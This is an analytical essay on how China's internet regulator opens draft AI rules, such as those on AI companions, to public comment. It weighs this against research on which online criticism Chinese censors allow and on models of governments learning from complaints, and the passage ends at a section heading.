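# Public consultation on AI rules in authoritarian states: permitted criticism, responsiveness and legitimacy

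## How draft AI rules are opened to public comment in China

In a public consultation on AI rules, a government publishes a draft, accepts written comments, and then issues the final text. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment. Elected governments use it routinely, and some authoritarian governments use it too. For AI, the main case is China, where the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has put several AI rules out for comment since 2021. The practice seems odd in a country that censors much of the political opinion people offer without being asked. One explanation is that being consulted makes people more willing to accept the government's authority, perhaps even its own use of AI. Another is that officials need to know whether a rule will work, and the firms and ministries it affects can tell them.

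### One draft, from publication to final rule

On 27 December 2025, the CAC released draft measures on "human-like" AI services, meaning products, such as AI companions, that imitate a human personality and engage their users emotionally. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the draft in English the same evening in a short item, *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025). Most of the 32 articles set out duties for the companies that run such services. The companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, remind them to pause after two hours, and have a human take over the conversation when a user speaks of suicide. The CAC left the starting date blank.

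In *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) invited "the public" to comment on draft rules for human-like AI interaction services. Comments could be sent by e-mail or by letter to the CAC's technology bureau in Beijing, with the name of the draft on the envelope. The deadline was 25 January 2026, which gave people 30 days, counting both the first and the last. Brussee (2026) explains in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* that people can sometimes also comment on the CAC's legislative drafts through an online Ministry of Justice portal, though this notice did not mention it. "The public" includes citizens, civil society groups, and both Chinese and foreign companies. The CAC has no standing arrangement for discussing comments with the people or organizations that sent them.

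The deadline does not seem to have been strictly enforced. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) described the CAC as still soliciting feedback on 26 February, a month after the formal close. By then TC260, the technical standards committee under the CAC, had called for submissions on a standard to go with the rule. The standard was important because the draft rule applied to "emotional interaction" and nobody had settled what counts as one. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, published a test with three criteria: the system has an emotion-recognition function switched on, the results affect its output, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. A dialogue that met two of them would fall under the rule. Hong regularly helps draft the standards, and his test is a very different sort of contribution from a parent's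 e-mail about a teenager and a chatbot.

The final measures came out on 10 April 2026, 75 days after comments closed, and took effect on 15 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft Interim Measures* (2026). The CAC had drafted alone but it did not sign alone. Four other bodies joined it: the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, as lawyers set out in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). So a second round of bargaining, among ministries, very probably ran beside the public one. (How far the text itself changed is a matter for the later section on responsiveness.)

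After consultation, the CAC published the final rule and a news release. For its 2023 rule on generative AI, officials also published questions and answers on the rule's background, scope and principles, available as Fushun Municipal Government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. Brussee reports that the CAC never shares the comments it receives, so he had to guess which topics people found contentious. China's legislature has disclosed a little more. USCBC's *Rulemaking in China* relays its count for the draft Foreign Investment Law, 1,399 submissions from 391 "persons", a category that includes organisations. Outsiders see a comment on a CAC draft only if its author publishes it, as several Chinese experts did with their criticisms of the generative AI draft in 2023.

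### What the law requires

How much consultation a Chinese rule must go through depends on what kind of document it is.

Laws rank highest and are passed by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2023) requires a bill before the Standing Committee to go out for public comment for at least 30 days unless the committee's leadership decides otherwise. China had no law devoted to AI in January 2026, when *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) reviewed the human-like AI draft, so the CAC had to base the draft on the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and half a dozen other texts.

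A document is an administrative regulation if the Premier signs it as an order of the State Council, China's cabinet, as NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) explains. The drafting agency must normally take public comments for 30 days, but the State Council can decide not to consult the public.

Departmental rules, which ministries and similar bodies issue within their own fields, rank below these. The main AI rules are of this type. For example, the human-like AI measures are Order No. 21 of the CAC and its four co-signers, according to the translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

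Administrative normative documents rank lowest. Shaanxi Provincial Government's *陕西省行政规范性文件制定和监督管理办法* (2018) defines them as documents that fall short of a formal rule but are generally binding and apply repeatedly. The State Council requires public comment on them only when they amount to a "major" decision. The CAC has gone beyond this requirement by systematically opening them to comment since 2019.

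The 30-day requirement for departmental rules took effect in May 2018 under the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017). A drafting body must publish the draft with an explanation and take comments for a period "generally" no shorter than 30 days, unless the law requires secrecy. No one has specified when a shorter period is allowed. Balla and Xie, who compare the Chinese and American procedures in *The Eagle and the Dragon*, stress that regulators still decide whether to consult at all. Foreign companies had lobbied for 60 to 90 days because they need time to translate the draft and then their objections. The CAC has stayed close to the minimum in its AI consultations. Agencies rarely publish a draft for a second round of comments, whereas the legislature often does, according to Brookings' *Open government developments in China*.

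Some of the less noticed articles in the State Council's procedure matter more for who gets heard. Ministries that share authority over a subject must make the rule jointly, and a rule that one of them makes alone is void. The drafting body must consult other ministries whose duties the rule touches. It must then send its legal office a summary of the opinions it received and an account of how it handled those of the parties concerned, and the legal office checks that it handled them properly. Every AI rule of this kind should therefore have an internal paper trail. In *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), Jamie Horsley, a scholar of Chinese law, found the lack of any duty to explain publicly what became of the comments "particularly disappointing", since the agencies have to write most of the explanation anyway. Citizens also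 cannot challenge the resulting regulation in court and can only propose that a higher body review it for conflict with a superior law.

The same reform gave the Communist Party a formal place in the procedure. Rules must carry out the Party's line, and drafters must report rules on major economic or social matters to the Party committee at their level. Horsley thought this had more to do with oversight than with meddling in a process that was becoming more open, though she called the trend disturbing.

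Party and state are harder to separate in the CAC, which is both. It functions as a Party institution under the Central Propaganda Department, but it also has a state "nameplate" under which it issues rules and punishes violations. According to Brussee, its Party identity gives it weight against the ministries, while its state identity, with its administrative law and comment periods, gives its rules legitimacy. The CAC consults the public only as a state body. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a list of new rules for April 2026, includes an example of each role. On 3 April the CAC, as a state body, published draft rules on digital humans and asked for comments. The next day, as a Party body, it issued a notice on tipping in live streams, which took effect the same day.

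The State Council has since revised the procedure for administrative regulations, effective 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports a fast track for regulations that are urgent, narrow and free of serious dispute. A Ministry of Justice official told Zhang (2026), in an interview for the *People's Daily*, that drafters must uphold "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's term for its form of popular participation, and listen to citizens, companies, trade associations and chambers of commerce. The revision does not cover departmental rules, so it does not change how the CAC usually makes rules on AI.

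### AI drafts opened to comment, 2021 to 2026

- **Recommendation algorithms:** draft in 2021, final text on 4 January 2022, in force from 1 March 2022.
- **Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media):** draft on 28 January 2022, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) translates; in force from 10 January 2023.
- **Generative AI:** draft on 11 April 2023 and final text on 13 July, the dates in PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Comments closed on 10 May.
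- **Labels for AI-generated content:** draft in 2024, in force from 1 September 2025.
- **AI ethics review:** draft in 2025, from the industry ministry. Ten departments issued the final measures in spring 2026, on 20 March according to Latham & Watkins and on 2 April according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.
- **Human-like AI services:** comments from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, final text on 10 April 2026.
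- **Digital virtual humans:** draft on 3 April 2026. Comments closed on 6 May, as Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026) records.

Most of these rules deal with services that companies offer to the public. None is a general rule about how the police, the courts or local governments may use AI.

### What consultation is not

Notice and comment differs from other ways in which Chinese citizens address their government, though studies of one are often quoted as evidence about another. In deliberation, officials and citizens meet and reach a decision together. A comment period involves no such meeting, and officials have usually finished their internal discussions before it starts. Petitioning, which goes through China's "letters and visits" offices, starts with a citizen who has a grievance and wants it put right. So does a call to a government complaint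 hotline, though the problem is usually smaller and more local, such as a broken street lamp. Petitioners and callers are complaining about something that has already happened, and they can tell whether anyone fixed it. People who comment on a draft AI rule are responding to the government's invitation to discuss a text that does not yet bind anyone, and they will probably never learn whether their comments made a difference. A finding that hotlines make people happier with their city is therefore weak evidence about consultation on draft rules, unless an argument connects the two.

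The CAC also regularly holds closed meetings with selected firms and experts. These are generally separate from the public comment period, though they may continue while it runs. This makes it hard for researchers to tell why a final rule differs from its draft, because the change may have come from the public comments, the closed meetings or another ministry.

### The claim under test

Political scientists have long suspected that consultation helps authoritarian governments keep public acceptance. Balla and Xie's *Diffusion or Abandonment* treats notice and comment as one of the reforms by which the Party, which has no multi-party elections to point to, tries to maintain its legitimacy, meaning the public's belief that it is right to accept the Party's authority and rules. A more specific version of this argument, which depends on six premises, is that letting people complain about AI companies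 makes the state appear to listen and to discipline those companies, and that the resulting goodwill extends to the state's own AI.

1. The government allows some criticism and removes other criticism. If it removed everything, there would be nothing to channel, and if it removed nothing, the choice of target would be the public's own.
2. The government gains information and calm from what it allows. It learns what is going wrong, and people who have an official outlet have less reason to organise outside it.
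3. The AI rules opened to comment bind firms more than the state. The list above points that way, but the exemptions for state bodies need a closer look.
4. Criticism therefore lands on firms. Someone whom the CAC asks how companion apps should treat lonely users will write about companion apps, and not about facial recognition at the railway station.
5. Being consulted raises acceptance. This could hold even if the CAC threw every letter away, since consultation may improve the standing of a policy without changing a word of it.
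6. That acceptance extends to the state's own AI, such as systems that police, courts and local governments run.

None of these is absurd, but the claim needs all of them. Someone who gave each a four in five chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the claim about a one in four chance. They aren't independent (the fourth depends heavily on the third), so the figure is only a reason not to accept the claim too readily. The sixth looks the weakest, since a woman may be delighted that the CAC has restricted an app her son was hooked on and still dislike the camera outside her door.

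The claim is about whether consultations make state AI more acceptable, which they might or might not do regardless of what officials in Beijing intend.

### The rival view

The rival view is that consultation is ordinary policymaking and needs little explanation. A regulator writing rules for a technology that changes every few months doesn't know what those rules will disrupt, so it publishes a draft to find out from those who do, chiefly other ministries, firms and experts. On this view, ordinary citizens may also comment, but the consultation is not meant for them.

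Brussee comes closest to this position. He compared the CAC's drafts with its final texts up to 2023 and concludes that the regulator's own preferences and the number of agencies involved shape the outcome more than public controversy does. In his account, consultation brings out the tension within the system between security and economic development and helps officials adjust the balance. He also points to business influence. While officials were drafting the E-Commerce Law, internet companies sent reports directly to the leadership and had their own practices written into the text, and the term "deep synthesis" entered the AI rules through corporate lobbying. He is cautious about causal claims because only 25 documents had gone from draft to final version.

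The two views can both be right, since a procedure that officials run to hear from firms may still give newspaper readers the impression that the government asks before it acts. But if consultation is meant to win over the public, the CAC should advertise how many people commented and what it changed in response, and it doesn't publish the comments. That somewhat favours the view that officials consult to hear from firms. The evidence is not conclusive, because publishing the comments would also show critics how many others had made the same complaint. A government that worries about people acting together has reason to avoid that, even when it would like credit for listening.

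## Permitted criticism: what may be said and what is removed

The claim about AI consultations assumes that the Chinese government allows some criticism and removes the rest. Nearly all scholars of Chinese censorship would accept this, but they disagree about which criticism is allowed and which is removed. The answer affects what a consultation on AI rules can do.

Permitted criticism is criticism that a government could suppress but chooses to allow. It differs from free speech because the speaker has no right to it. A blogger's complaint about food prices could still be removed after staying up for a year. Permitted criticism also excludes posts that the censors missed. A post may survive because censors read it and didn't object or because they never saw it, and telling these cases apart requires knowing how much censors catch when they are trying.

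Solicited criticism responds to an official invitation to comment. An e-mail to the CAC criticizing its draft on AI companions is one example. Such invitations are common. *Is Consultation the New Normal?* (2017) covers the online consultations of more than a hundred central ministries and provincial governments. Most solicited criticism is presumably permitted, but people also publish a great deal of unsolicited criticism, and much of that stays up too.

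### Catching posts before the censors did

Scholars used to assume that Chinese censors removed criticism of the state to make public opinion look more favourable. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested this against the hypothesis that censors remove whatever might help people act together outside the government's control, whether or not it criticises the state.

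Censors at the time worked mostly by hand, reading posts after they went up and usually deleting the ones they rejected within 24 hours. In the first half of 2011, the researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still there. Deletions were easy to recognise because many sites replaced the post with a notice, which sometimes showed cartoon police officers.

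The researchers picked 85 topic areas and sorted them into three groups by expected political sensitivity. The dissident artist Ai Weiwei was in the high group, the one-child policy in the middle and an online video game in the low group. They collected about 3.7 million posts and closely analyzed a random sample of some 127,000. Expected sensitivity predicted removal surprisingly poorly. Censors removed 24% of the posts in the high group, 17% in the middle and 16% in the low.

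Timing predicted much more. Online discussion comes in bursts, and King and colleagues traced each of the 87 they found to an event in the news. They sorted the events into five types: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. An event had collective action potential if it involved a protest or a crowd offline, concerned people who had organised such things before, or touched on nationalist feeling that had previously led to protest. They classified events rather than individual posts, so a post calling the protesters fools fell into this category too.

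Their measure, "censorship magnitude", is the percentage of posts on a topic removed during a burst minus the percentage removed at other times. If censors delete 5% of posts about a town in ordinary weeks and 32% in the week of a riot, the magnitude is 27 points, which is the average they found for collective action events. The average was −1 for policy events and −4 for other news. Pornography and criticism of the censors were heavily removed all the time, whether or not there was a burst.

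These numbers don't show whether criticism itself leads to removal, since people writing about a riot may be angrier. So the researchers compared critical and supportive posts about the same events. Censors removed about 80% of both kinds of post about three events with collective action potential, which were Ai's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing. They removed about 10% of both kinds about the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. They took down a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's work on housing, but left up one that described the city of Yulin as "a place where officials all have mistresses".

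Censors even suppressed talk of a run on salt, which began with a rumour that the iodine in it would protect people from radiation after the Fukushima accident. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had sent crowds into the shops.

This evidence also largely resolves the worry that censors left criticism up because they missed it. Censors who can remove four fifths of the posts about a riot could surely have removed more than a tenth of the complaints about food prices. When the researchers read the posts that survived during a collective action burst, they found that most only shared a keyword with the event.

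King and colleagues' software missed anything that a website blocked before publication, and it could not record what people decided not to write. They also did not study arrests or threats. They concede that the discussions they couldn't observe are probably the ones the government cares about most.

### An experiment with 1,200 posts

To find out what happens before publication, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 different posts between April and July 2013. Chinese speakers wrote the posts to resemble real ones on current news. The researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts. An account that supported the government over a protest would criticise it over an unrelated policy, or the other way round, so that no account took both sides of one issue.

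The protests and other collective action events included a Tibetan woman's self-immolation, a village's fight over land taken for a golf course, a new album by Ai Weiwei, and deadly clashes in Xinjiang. Writing about one of these events raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points compared with writing about other news. Whether the writer supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference.

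The experiment also found that two thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review before publishing them. They held 40% of all the posts submitted, and 63% of those never appeared. The sites mostly used keywords to choose which posts to hold, and the keywords worked badly. They caught slightly more posts supporting the government than opposing it, apparently because people who praise an anti-corruption drive often use the word "corruption". A blocked post is therefore poor evidence that anyone in Beijing objected to it.

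The researchers then set up a small social media site inside China, closed to the public, and licensed the software that real sites use. Support staff at the software company advised them on how to satisfy the government and recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The rules were vague. Private sites tended to publish posts first and delete them later, because they depend on traffic. Government-run sites held back far more posts, because an employee who let the wrong one through could lose his job. Companies therefore make many of the decisions about what stays up by guessing what the state wants.

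King and colleagues also checked whether censors tolerated criticism of China's top leader. In December 2013 Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people used the visit to argue online about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. Censors removed 18% of the posts critical of Xi and 14% of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Criticism that officials had asked for

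Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 sample coincided with consultation campaigns, in which officials were asking the public to criticise policy proposals. King and colleagues had grouped this solicited criticism with unsolicited criticism. If censors spare solicited criticism but target unsolicited criticism, the two effects can cancel out in the average and produce a finding of no difference.

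Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people praise various policies online and 1,000 criticise them. Suppose also that 700 of the critics are responding to an official invitation, and that there is no sign of a protest.

| Posts about policy | Number | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Critical, solicited | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| Critical, unsolicited | 300 | 72 | 24% |
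| All critical posts | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

In this example, censors remove unsolicited criticism six times as often as solicited criticism and more than twice as often as praise. A researcher who sees only the first and last rows will miss this and conclude that censors treat praise and criticism alike.

The removal rates for criticism and praise are exactly equal only if censors are gentler with solicited criticism than with praise, which is a slightly odd assumption. If they remove 10% of both, the rate for all critical posts rises to 14.2%. That four-point gap is still easy to miss, as the posts about Xi and the steamed buns show. But if censors had removed unsolicited criticism at the 80% rate they applied to riots, the rate for all critical posts would have been 31%, a difference large enough to notice. Pooling solicited and unsolicited criticism could hide an effect that large only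 if nearly all the criticism in the sample was solicited.

The original thesis's collective action result still holds, but its claim that criticism by itself makes no difference deserves less confidence. Gueorguiev and Malesky ask only for "a more conservative version" of the thesis, after reanalysing the 2013 aggregate data, studying censorship directives and working through a statistical thought experiment. Their work shows that the null result on criticism is insecure. It is weaker evidence that censors seek out unsolicited criticism, partly because a post that coincides with a consultation is not necessarily a response to it.

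The 2014 experiment provides only limited evidence here because it randomised whether a post was for or against the government, but not whether officials had asked for opinions on the subject. Still, some of its subjects were ones on which no ministry would consult, such as the investigation of a vice-governor in Sichuan, or a gang-rape case involving the son of a well-known army performer. Even on these subjects, criticising the government made no clear difference to whether a post was censored. Officials had not invited comments on Xi's lunch either. These cases are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the reply, in which censors tolerate criticism only when officials have requested it.

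The reply supports the claim about AI consultations more than the original thesis does. If people can safely criticise policy at any time, a comment period on AI companions gives them little they didn't already have. But if criticism is safer while officials are asking for it, the officials who choose what to consult on also partly decide what people can safely complain about.

### Whether tolerance has narrowed since 2013

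The posts in the first study predate Xi's rule, and those in the second come from about its first year. Much of the later evidence points to less tolerance, but it comes from different places and none of it repeats the original measurements year by year.

An episode from 2016 suggests that an invitation to criticise offers limited protection. That April, Xi called for greater tolerance of online criticism in a speech on cybersecurity and information technology. The National Interest's *Xi's Free-Speech Pivot Echoes Mao* reports that he promised to accept criticism of the Party if it was constructive and "well-intentioned", and that comments appeared at first but later vanished. Cook (2016), in *China Media Bulletin*, recalls that international media noticed censors restricting negative comments about the speech itself. The episode shows that the government can withdraw its permission after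 people have relied on it. It doesn't prove that people who comment on drafts are at risk, because a leader's general encouragement is looser than a published draft with a deadline and a postal address.

Other researchers have redrawn the boundary around the subject of the criticism. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, argues that censors distinguish complaints about the government's performance from challenges to the Party's leading role, and are more permissive toward the first. In a review of the field, Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, cites several studies in which censors removed criticism and challenges to the Party's primacy although the posts called on nobody to do anything. On this account, a user can say that the CAC has drafted a bad rule on AI companions. She is on much thinner ice if she says that a Party body has no business writing rules for everyone.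 (Criticism of the state's own digital systems could fall on either side, and belongs to the later section on how criticism is steered.)

Well-known writers seem to face a harsher standard than anonymous users. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) uses a leaked database from a website that collects essays by Chinese intellectuals. The database holds 144,280 articles published between 2000 and 2020, including 5,406 that the site had deleted on state regulators' orders. The site tended to delete individual articles when they contradicted basic national policies, official history or the values the state promotes. It deleted everything by some authors, and the main predictor of this was an earlier derogatory attack on one of the Party's supreme leaders. Fame and a record in protest movements made little or no difference.

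That may not really contradict the steamed-bun result, because insulting Xi in an essay under one's own name is a more public act of defiance than grumbling about him on a forum. The essays also span twenty years, so the totals don't show whether censorship was stricter in 2019 than in 2005.

Criticism can also decline without being deleted. Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began to show users' locations after the authorities proposed such labels in 2021. In *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, Yang and Xu (2025) found that the labels did not deter critics overseas, but that commenting declined because users who discussed another province's affairs received a surge of hostile replies about where they came from. DeButts and Pan (2024) argue that political disengagement online may have profound consequences for the country.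 Disengagement also makes removal rates harder to interpret, since a platform whose angriest users have stopped posting will have less to delete and will look more tolerant.

Authorities can also limit criticism by preventing reporters from gathering the facts on which it depends. *Freedom of Expression* (2024), a chapter by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), records that in March 2024 local security personnel manhandled state television reporters during a live broadcast from a fatal gas explosion near Beijing. The incident provoked a good deal of online comment about press freedom because the reporters worked for Party outlets.

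Censors also remove non-political content. Yang (2024), in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, found a substantial amount of it among about 28 million censored posts. In survey experiments, censoring such content made censorship seem like a normal part of running the internet and increased support for it. Yang also found that censors blocked articles about liberal democracies mainly to keep readers from learning about democratic institutions. An article about how another country elects its parliament does not call for protest, so collective action potential, at least as King and colleagues coded it, cannot fully explain what is removed.

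### Users who report each other

Some removals begin with reports from ordinary users. In a Chinese survey by Yang (2025), in *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes*, more than half of respondents had flagged online content for removal. Those who had were also more supportive of censorship, but this could simply be because supporters are more likely to report content. Yang therefore ran an experiment that encouraged some participants to report posts on simulated social media pages. They were afterwards more supportive of the censorship apparatus than the other participants, though the experiment doesn't show how long this difference lasts.

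Weibo once gave its users a much larger role in moderation. *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System* (Zhao and Hu, 2025) covers eleven million cases that users reported between 2012 and 2021. Weibo could rule on a report, dismiss it, ignore it or pass it to a jury of users, who had 24 hours to vote and give their reasons. The juries effectively stopped in 2014, around the time the CAC was gaining power. When Weibo revived them in 2021, users had less influence than before.

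These cases contain little political criticism. Users complained about problems such as insults, harassment, plagiarism and false information. Zhao and Hu saw few posts that conflicted with state ideology, presumably because the platform had already deleted such posts. The archive is therefore a poor guide to how often citizens get each other's political opinions taken down.

But it matters that users can trigger a removal. Wang and Tan describe fans of a 2018 web series who reported one another's posts, which they call "participatory censorship". In such a case, the government may have had no objection to a post until a stranger complained. "Left standing by the government" therefore means something weaker than it did in 2011. It now means that no official, company or irritated reader has yet pressed for the post's removal.

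### One comment, three ways of sending it

A mother who has read the CAC's draft rules on AI companions might write that the reminder to pause after two hours is useless because her son clicks it away, and that the regulator has let children down.

Suppose first that she submits this through a ministry's comment portal. Her criticism is clearly solicited, but it is less obvious whether it is permitted, since it never appears in public and a censor has nothing to take down. Officials can leave it unread, and nobody else will know that she wrote it. We can't use the studies of deleted posts to estimate her chances of getting into trouble, and her harsh tone probably matters less than it would in public.

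Suppose she posts the same text on Weibo in mid-January 2026, while the consultation is open. Her complaint is about performance, it concerns a policy, and no protest is under way. Every account above predicts that the post will most likely stay up, as Chinese experts' criticisms of the 2023 generative AI draft circulated. The accounts disagree about what happens if she waits until March, after the consultation has closed. King and colleagues' account implies that the date makes no difference, while Gueorguiev and Malesky's implies that her risk should be higher. Posting matched texts inside and outside a comment period would test this disagreement directly, and better than any reanalysis of posts from 2011.

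In the third case she adds a line asking other parents to copy her text and send it to the CAC. The CAC would have solicited each of the resulting letters, but not the campaign. The theory of collective action potential gives two answers on whether censors would remove her post. Its general form covers people expressing themselves together at the prompting of someone other than the government, which describes her campaign. In 2011 censors removed local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental activist whom the central government backed, probably because he had a record of organising people. The coding rule is narrower and requires a crowd offline, a known organiser or nationalist anger, none of which is present in her case.

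The 2014 experiment includes one case close to the mother's. The women's rights advocate Ye Haiyan had protested outside a school whose principal had taken six girls to a hotel, and people elsewhere posted photographs of themselves online with copies of her sign. King and colleagues found no extra censorship of posts about this online campaign. On that evidence, the mother's post would survive. But this was a single campaign in 2013 against a school principal, whereas her post would target the regulator that supervises the platform. The 2023 consultation on the public security law, discussed later, is closer to her situation. A Weibo moderator who isn't sure whether her post is allowed has little to gain by leaving it up, so the risk of removal is probably higher than the 2014 result alone would suggest.

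## Complaints as information for the government

The mother who complains that her son clicks away the two-hour reminder tells the CAC something it may not know. If fear keeps her quiet, the CAC will go on believing that the reminder works. The second premise of the claim about AI consultations is that the government gains information and calm from the criticism it allows. This section examines how much a government can learn from complaints, and calm is discussed later.

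### Why frightened people make poor informants

A ruler who punishes criticism gets praise from both supporters and opponents, and can't tell them apart. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. Talgatova argues that such rulers need to know what members of the elite intend in order to handle threats from them, and what the public wants and resents in order to handle threats from below. Elected governments get much of this information from elections, opposition parties and a free press, whether they want it or not.

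The ruler also loses track of his own subordinates. A county official knows whether the builders of the new school skimped on steel, but the ministry in the capital knows only what he reports. The pupils' parents could correct him, but if the police visit parents who complain, the ministry has only the account of the official, who has the most to hide. It can send inspectors, but they are officials too and may prefer to report good news.

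Letting people complain helps with both problems but creates a new danger. If the ministry can read a complaint in the newspaper, so can everyone else, and unhappy people who see enough such complaints will realize that they are not alone. The formal models are about how a government can learn from criticism without helping its critics find out about each other.

### Models of useful criticism

Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, models a government that lets journalists investigate its lower officials but limits how much they may publish. Lorentzen first set out the argument in 2009. In the model, the central government first sets officials' pay, the punishment for an official whose community is the subject of a bad news story, and the number of such stories it will allow. Some officials then get a chance to be corrupt and decide whether to take it. Each community learns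 whether it is doing well or badly. This depends partly on its official's honesty and partly on the state of the whole country, which nobody observes directly. Journalists report on the communities that are doing badly until they reach the limit. The communities then read the news and decide whether to revolt. Only the discontented would gain from a revolt, and it is more likely to succeed the more people join.

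A hypothetical example shows why a limited press can work better than a free press or no press. A country has 100 counties, and good, middling and bad years are equally likely. The chance that a revolt succeeds equals the share of counties that join it. A county with a grievance joins if it thinks that chance is above 55%, assuming that every other county with a grievance also joins.

| Year | Counties with a grievance | Stories, no limit | Result | Stories, limit of 30 | Result |
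|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 10 | Quiet | 10 | Quiet |
| Middling | 30 | 30 | Quiet | 30 | Quiet |
| Bad | 60 | 60 | Revolt | 30 | Quiet |

With no limit on stories, a bad year produces 60, everyone works out that a revolt has a 60% chance of success, and the aggrieved counties rise up. If the limit is 30, a bad year looks the same as a middling one. People in an aggrieved county who see 30 stories should think a bad year twice as likely as a middling one, because twice as many counties have grievances in a bad year. They therefore estimate the chance of success as two thirds of 60% plus one third of 30%, which is 50%, and stay at home.

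The limit must be low enough that readers cannot tell a bad year from a middling one. If the government allowed 50 stories, the press would publish 50 in a bad year and 30 in a middling one, so readers could tell the difference and the revolt would go ahead. A total blackout would also prevent the revolt in this example (an aggrieved county would put the chance of a bad year at 46%), but it would expose no officials. Over one year of each kind, a free press exposes 100 failing counties and the limited press 70. A corrupt official weighs the punishment against his chance of exposure, so under the limit the government must make the punishment about 43% harsher to deter him equally well.

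Another drawback of censorship in this model is that it keeps information from the government as well as the public. When the government stops the thirty-first story, it doesn't learn which other counties are failing, or whether the year is middling or bad.

The model predicts that a government will allow more reporting when corruption does it more harm, and when its own inspectors and police are worse at catching corrupt officials. It will prefer limited reporting to a free press when it has a lot to lose from being overthrown. These predictions depend on keeping the stories local, because a journalist who could report the national total would reveal what the government needs to hide. Lorentzen's extension of the model shows why a regime may allow less reporting when people get more information it can't control, such as from the internet, since that information adds to the bad news and the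 regime can tolerate only so much.

Chinese journalism in the 1990s and 2000s fits this fairly well. State television started an investigative programme in 1994. A newspaper later exposed the spread of HIV through blood donation in villages in Henan, and a television journalist exposed slavery in the brick kilns of Shanxi. Journalists knew they could investigate low-level officials ("flies") but should leave senior ones ("tigers") alone. The producers of one investigative show reportedly had a quota for negative stories. Lorentzen puts most weight on the timing. The Central Propaganda Department would let reporters work on a scandal for a while and then order them to stop, as it did after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, whereas a government that simply disliked bad news would have stopped these stories at the start.

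A news story criticising a county chief does not prove that the central government wanted information, because there are other reasons to allow such criticism. According to *“Supervision by Public Opinion” or by Government Officials?* (2017), it helps the central government make local officials comply and also earns it public favour. Local leaders use criticism too, to establish their authority over their subordinates.

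Lorentzen has applied the same reasoning to street protest. A government that tolerates small protests over wages or other economic complaints learns which groups are dangerously unhappy and which local officials are failing. He predicts that protests will be most common where discontent is moderate. Few people have a reason to march when discontent is very low, and the government presumably can't risk letting them when it is very high.

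Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who chooses between a free press and a secret police to control his officials. As Lorentzen summarises their model, a dictator with abundant natural resources is more likely to suppress the press and rely on the police. Oil revenue keeps coming in even when officials govern badly, so he has less need of the information a free press provides. Media freedom is all or nothing in this model, so the model is a poor guide to a country that allows reporting on some scandals and censors it on others.

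Jidong Chen and Yiqing Xu argue that an authoritarian government can benefit from letting citizens voice opinions where other citizens can hear them. If the discussion reveals a widely shared grievance, the government learns of it too and can change its policy before anyone acts, while citizens who find that they disagree are less likely to act together. A government should therefore be more willing to allow public discussion of subjects on which it expects people to disagree. AI companions may well be such a subject, with parents and lonely adults taking different sides.

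In *Information Manipulation and Reform in Authoritarian Regimes*, Chen and Xu (2017) present a second model, in which the government can either make its existing policy look more popular than it is or enact a costly reform. A government that can make concessions has less reason to manipulate information, so people find the government more credible. On this account, information about what people want is more valuable to a government that can act on it.

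Consultations on AI rules differ from all of these cases in that the CAC keeps the comments it receives private. In Lorentzen's model the government and the public read the same stories, and in Chen and Xu's citizens hear one another. In the constructed example, a consultation would be like having all 60 aggrieved counties write privately to the capital in a bad year, so that the government learned of every county's grievance but no county knew about the other 59.

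Private comments are safer for the government than public criticism, but officials can more easily lose them or leave them unread. A letter about a corrupt official may land on his own desk, while a newspaper story about him reaches his superiors whether he likes it or not. This gives the government a reason to allow some public criticism.

### What Chinese officials do with comments

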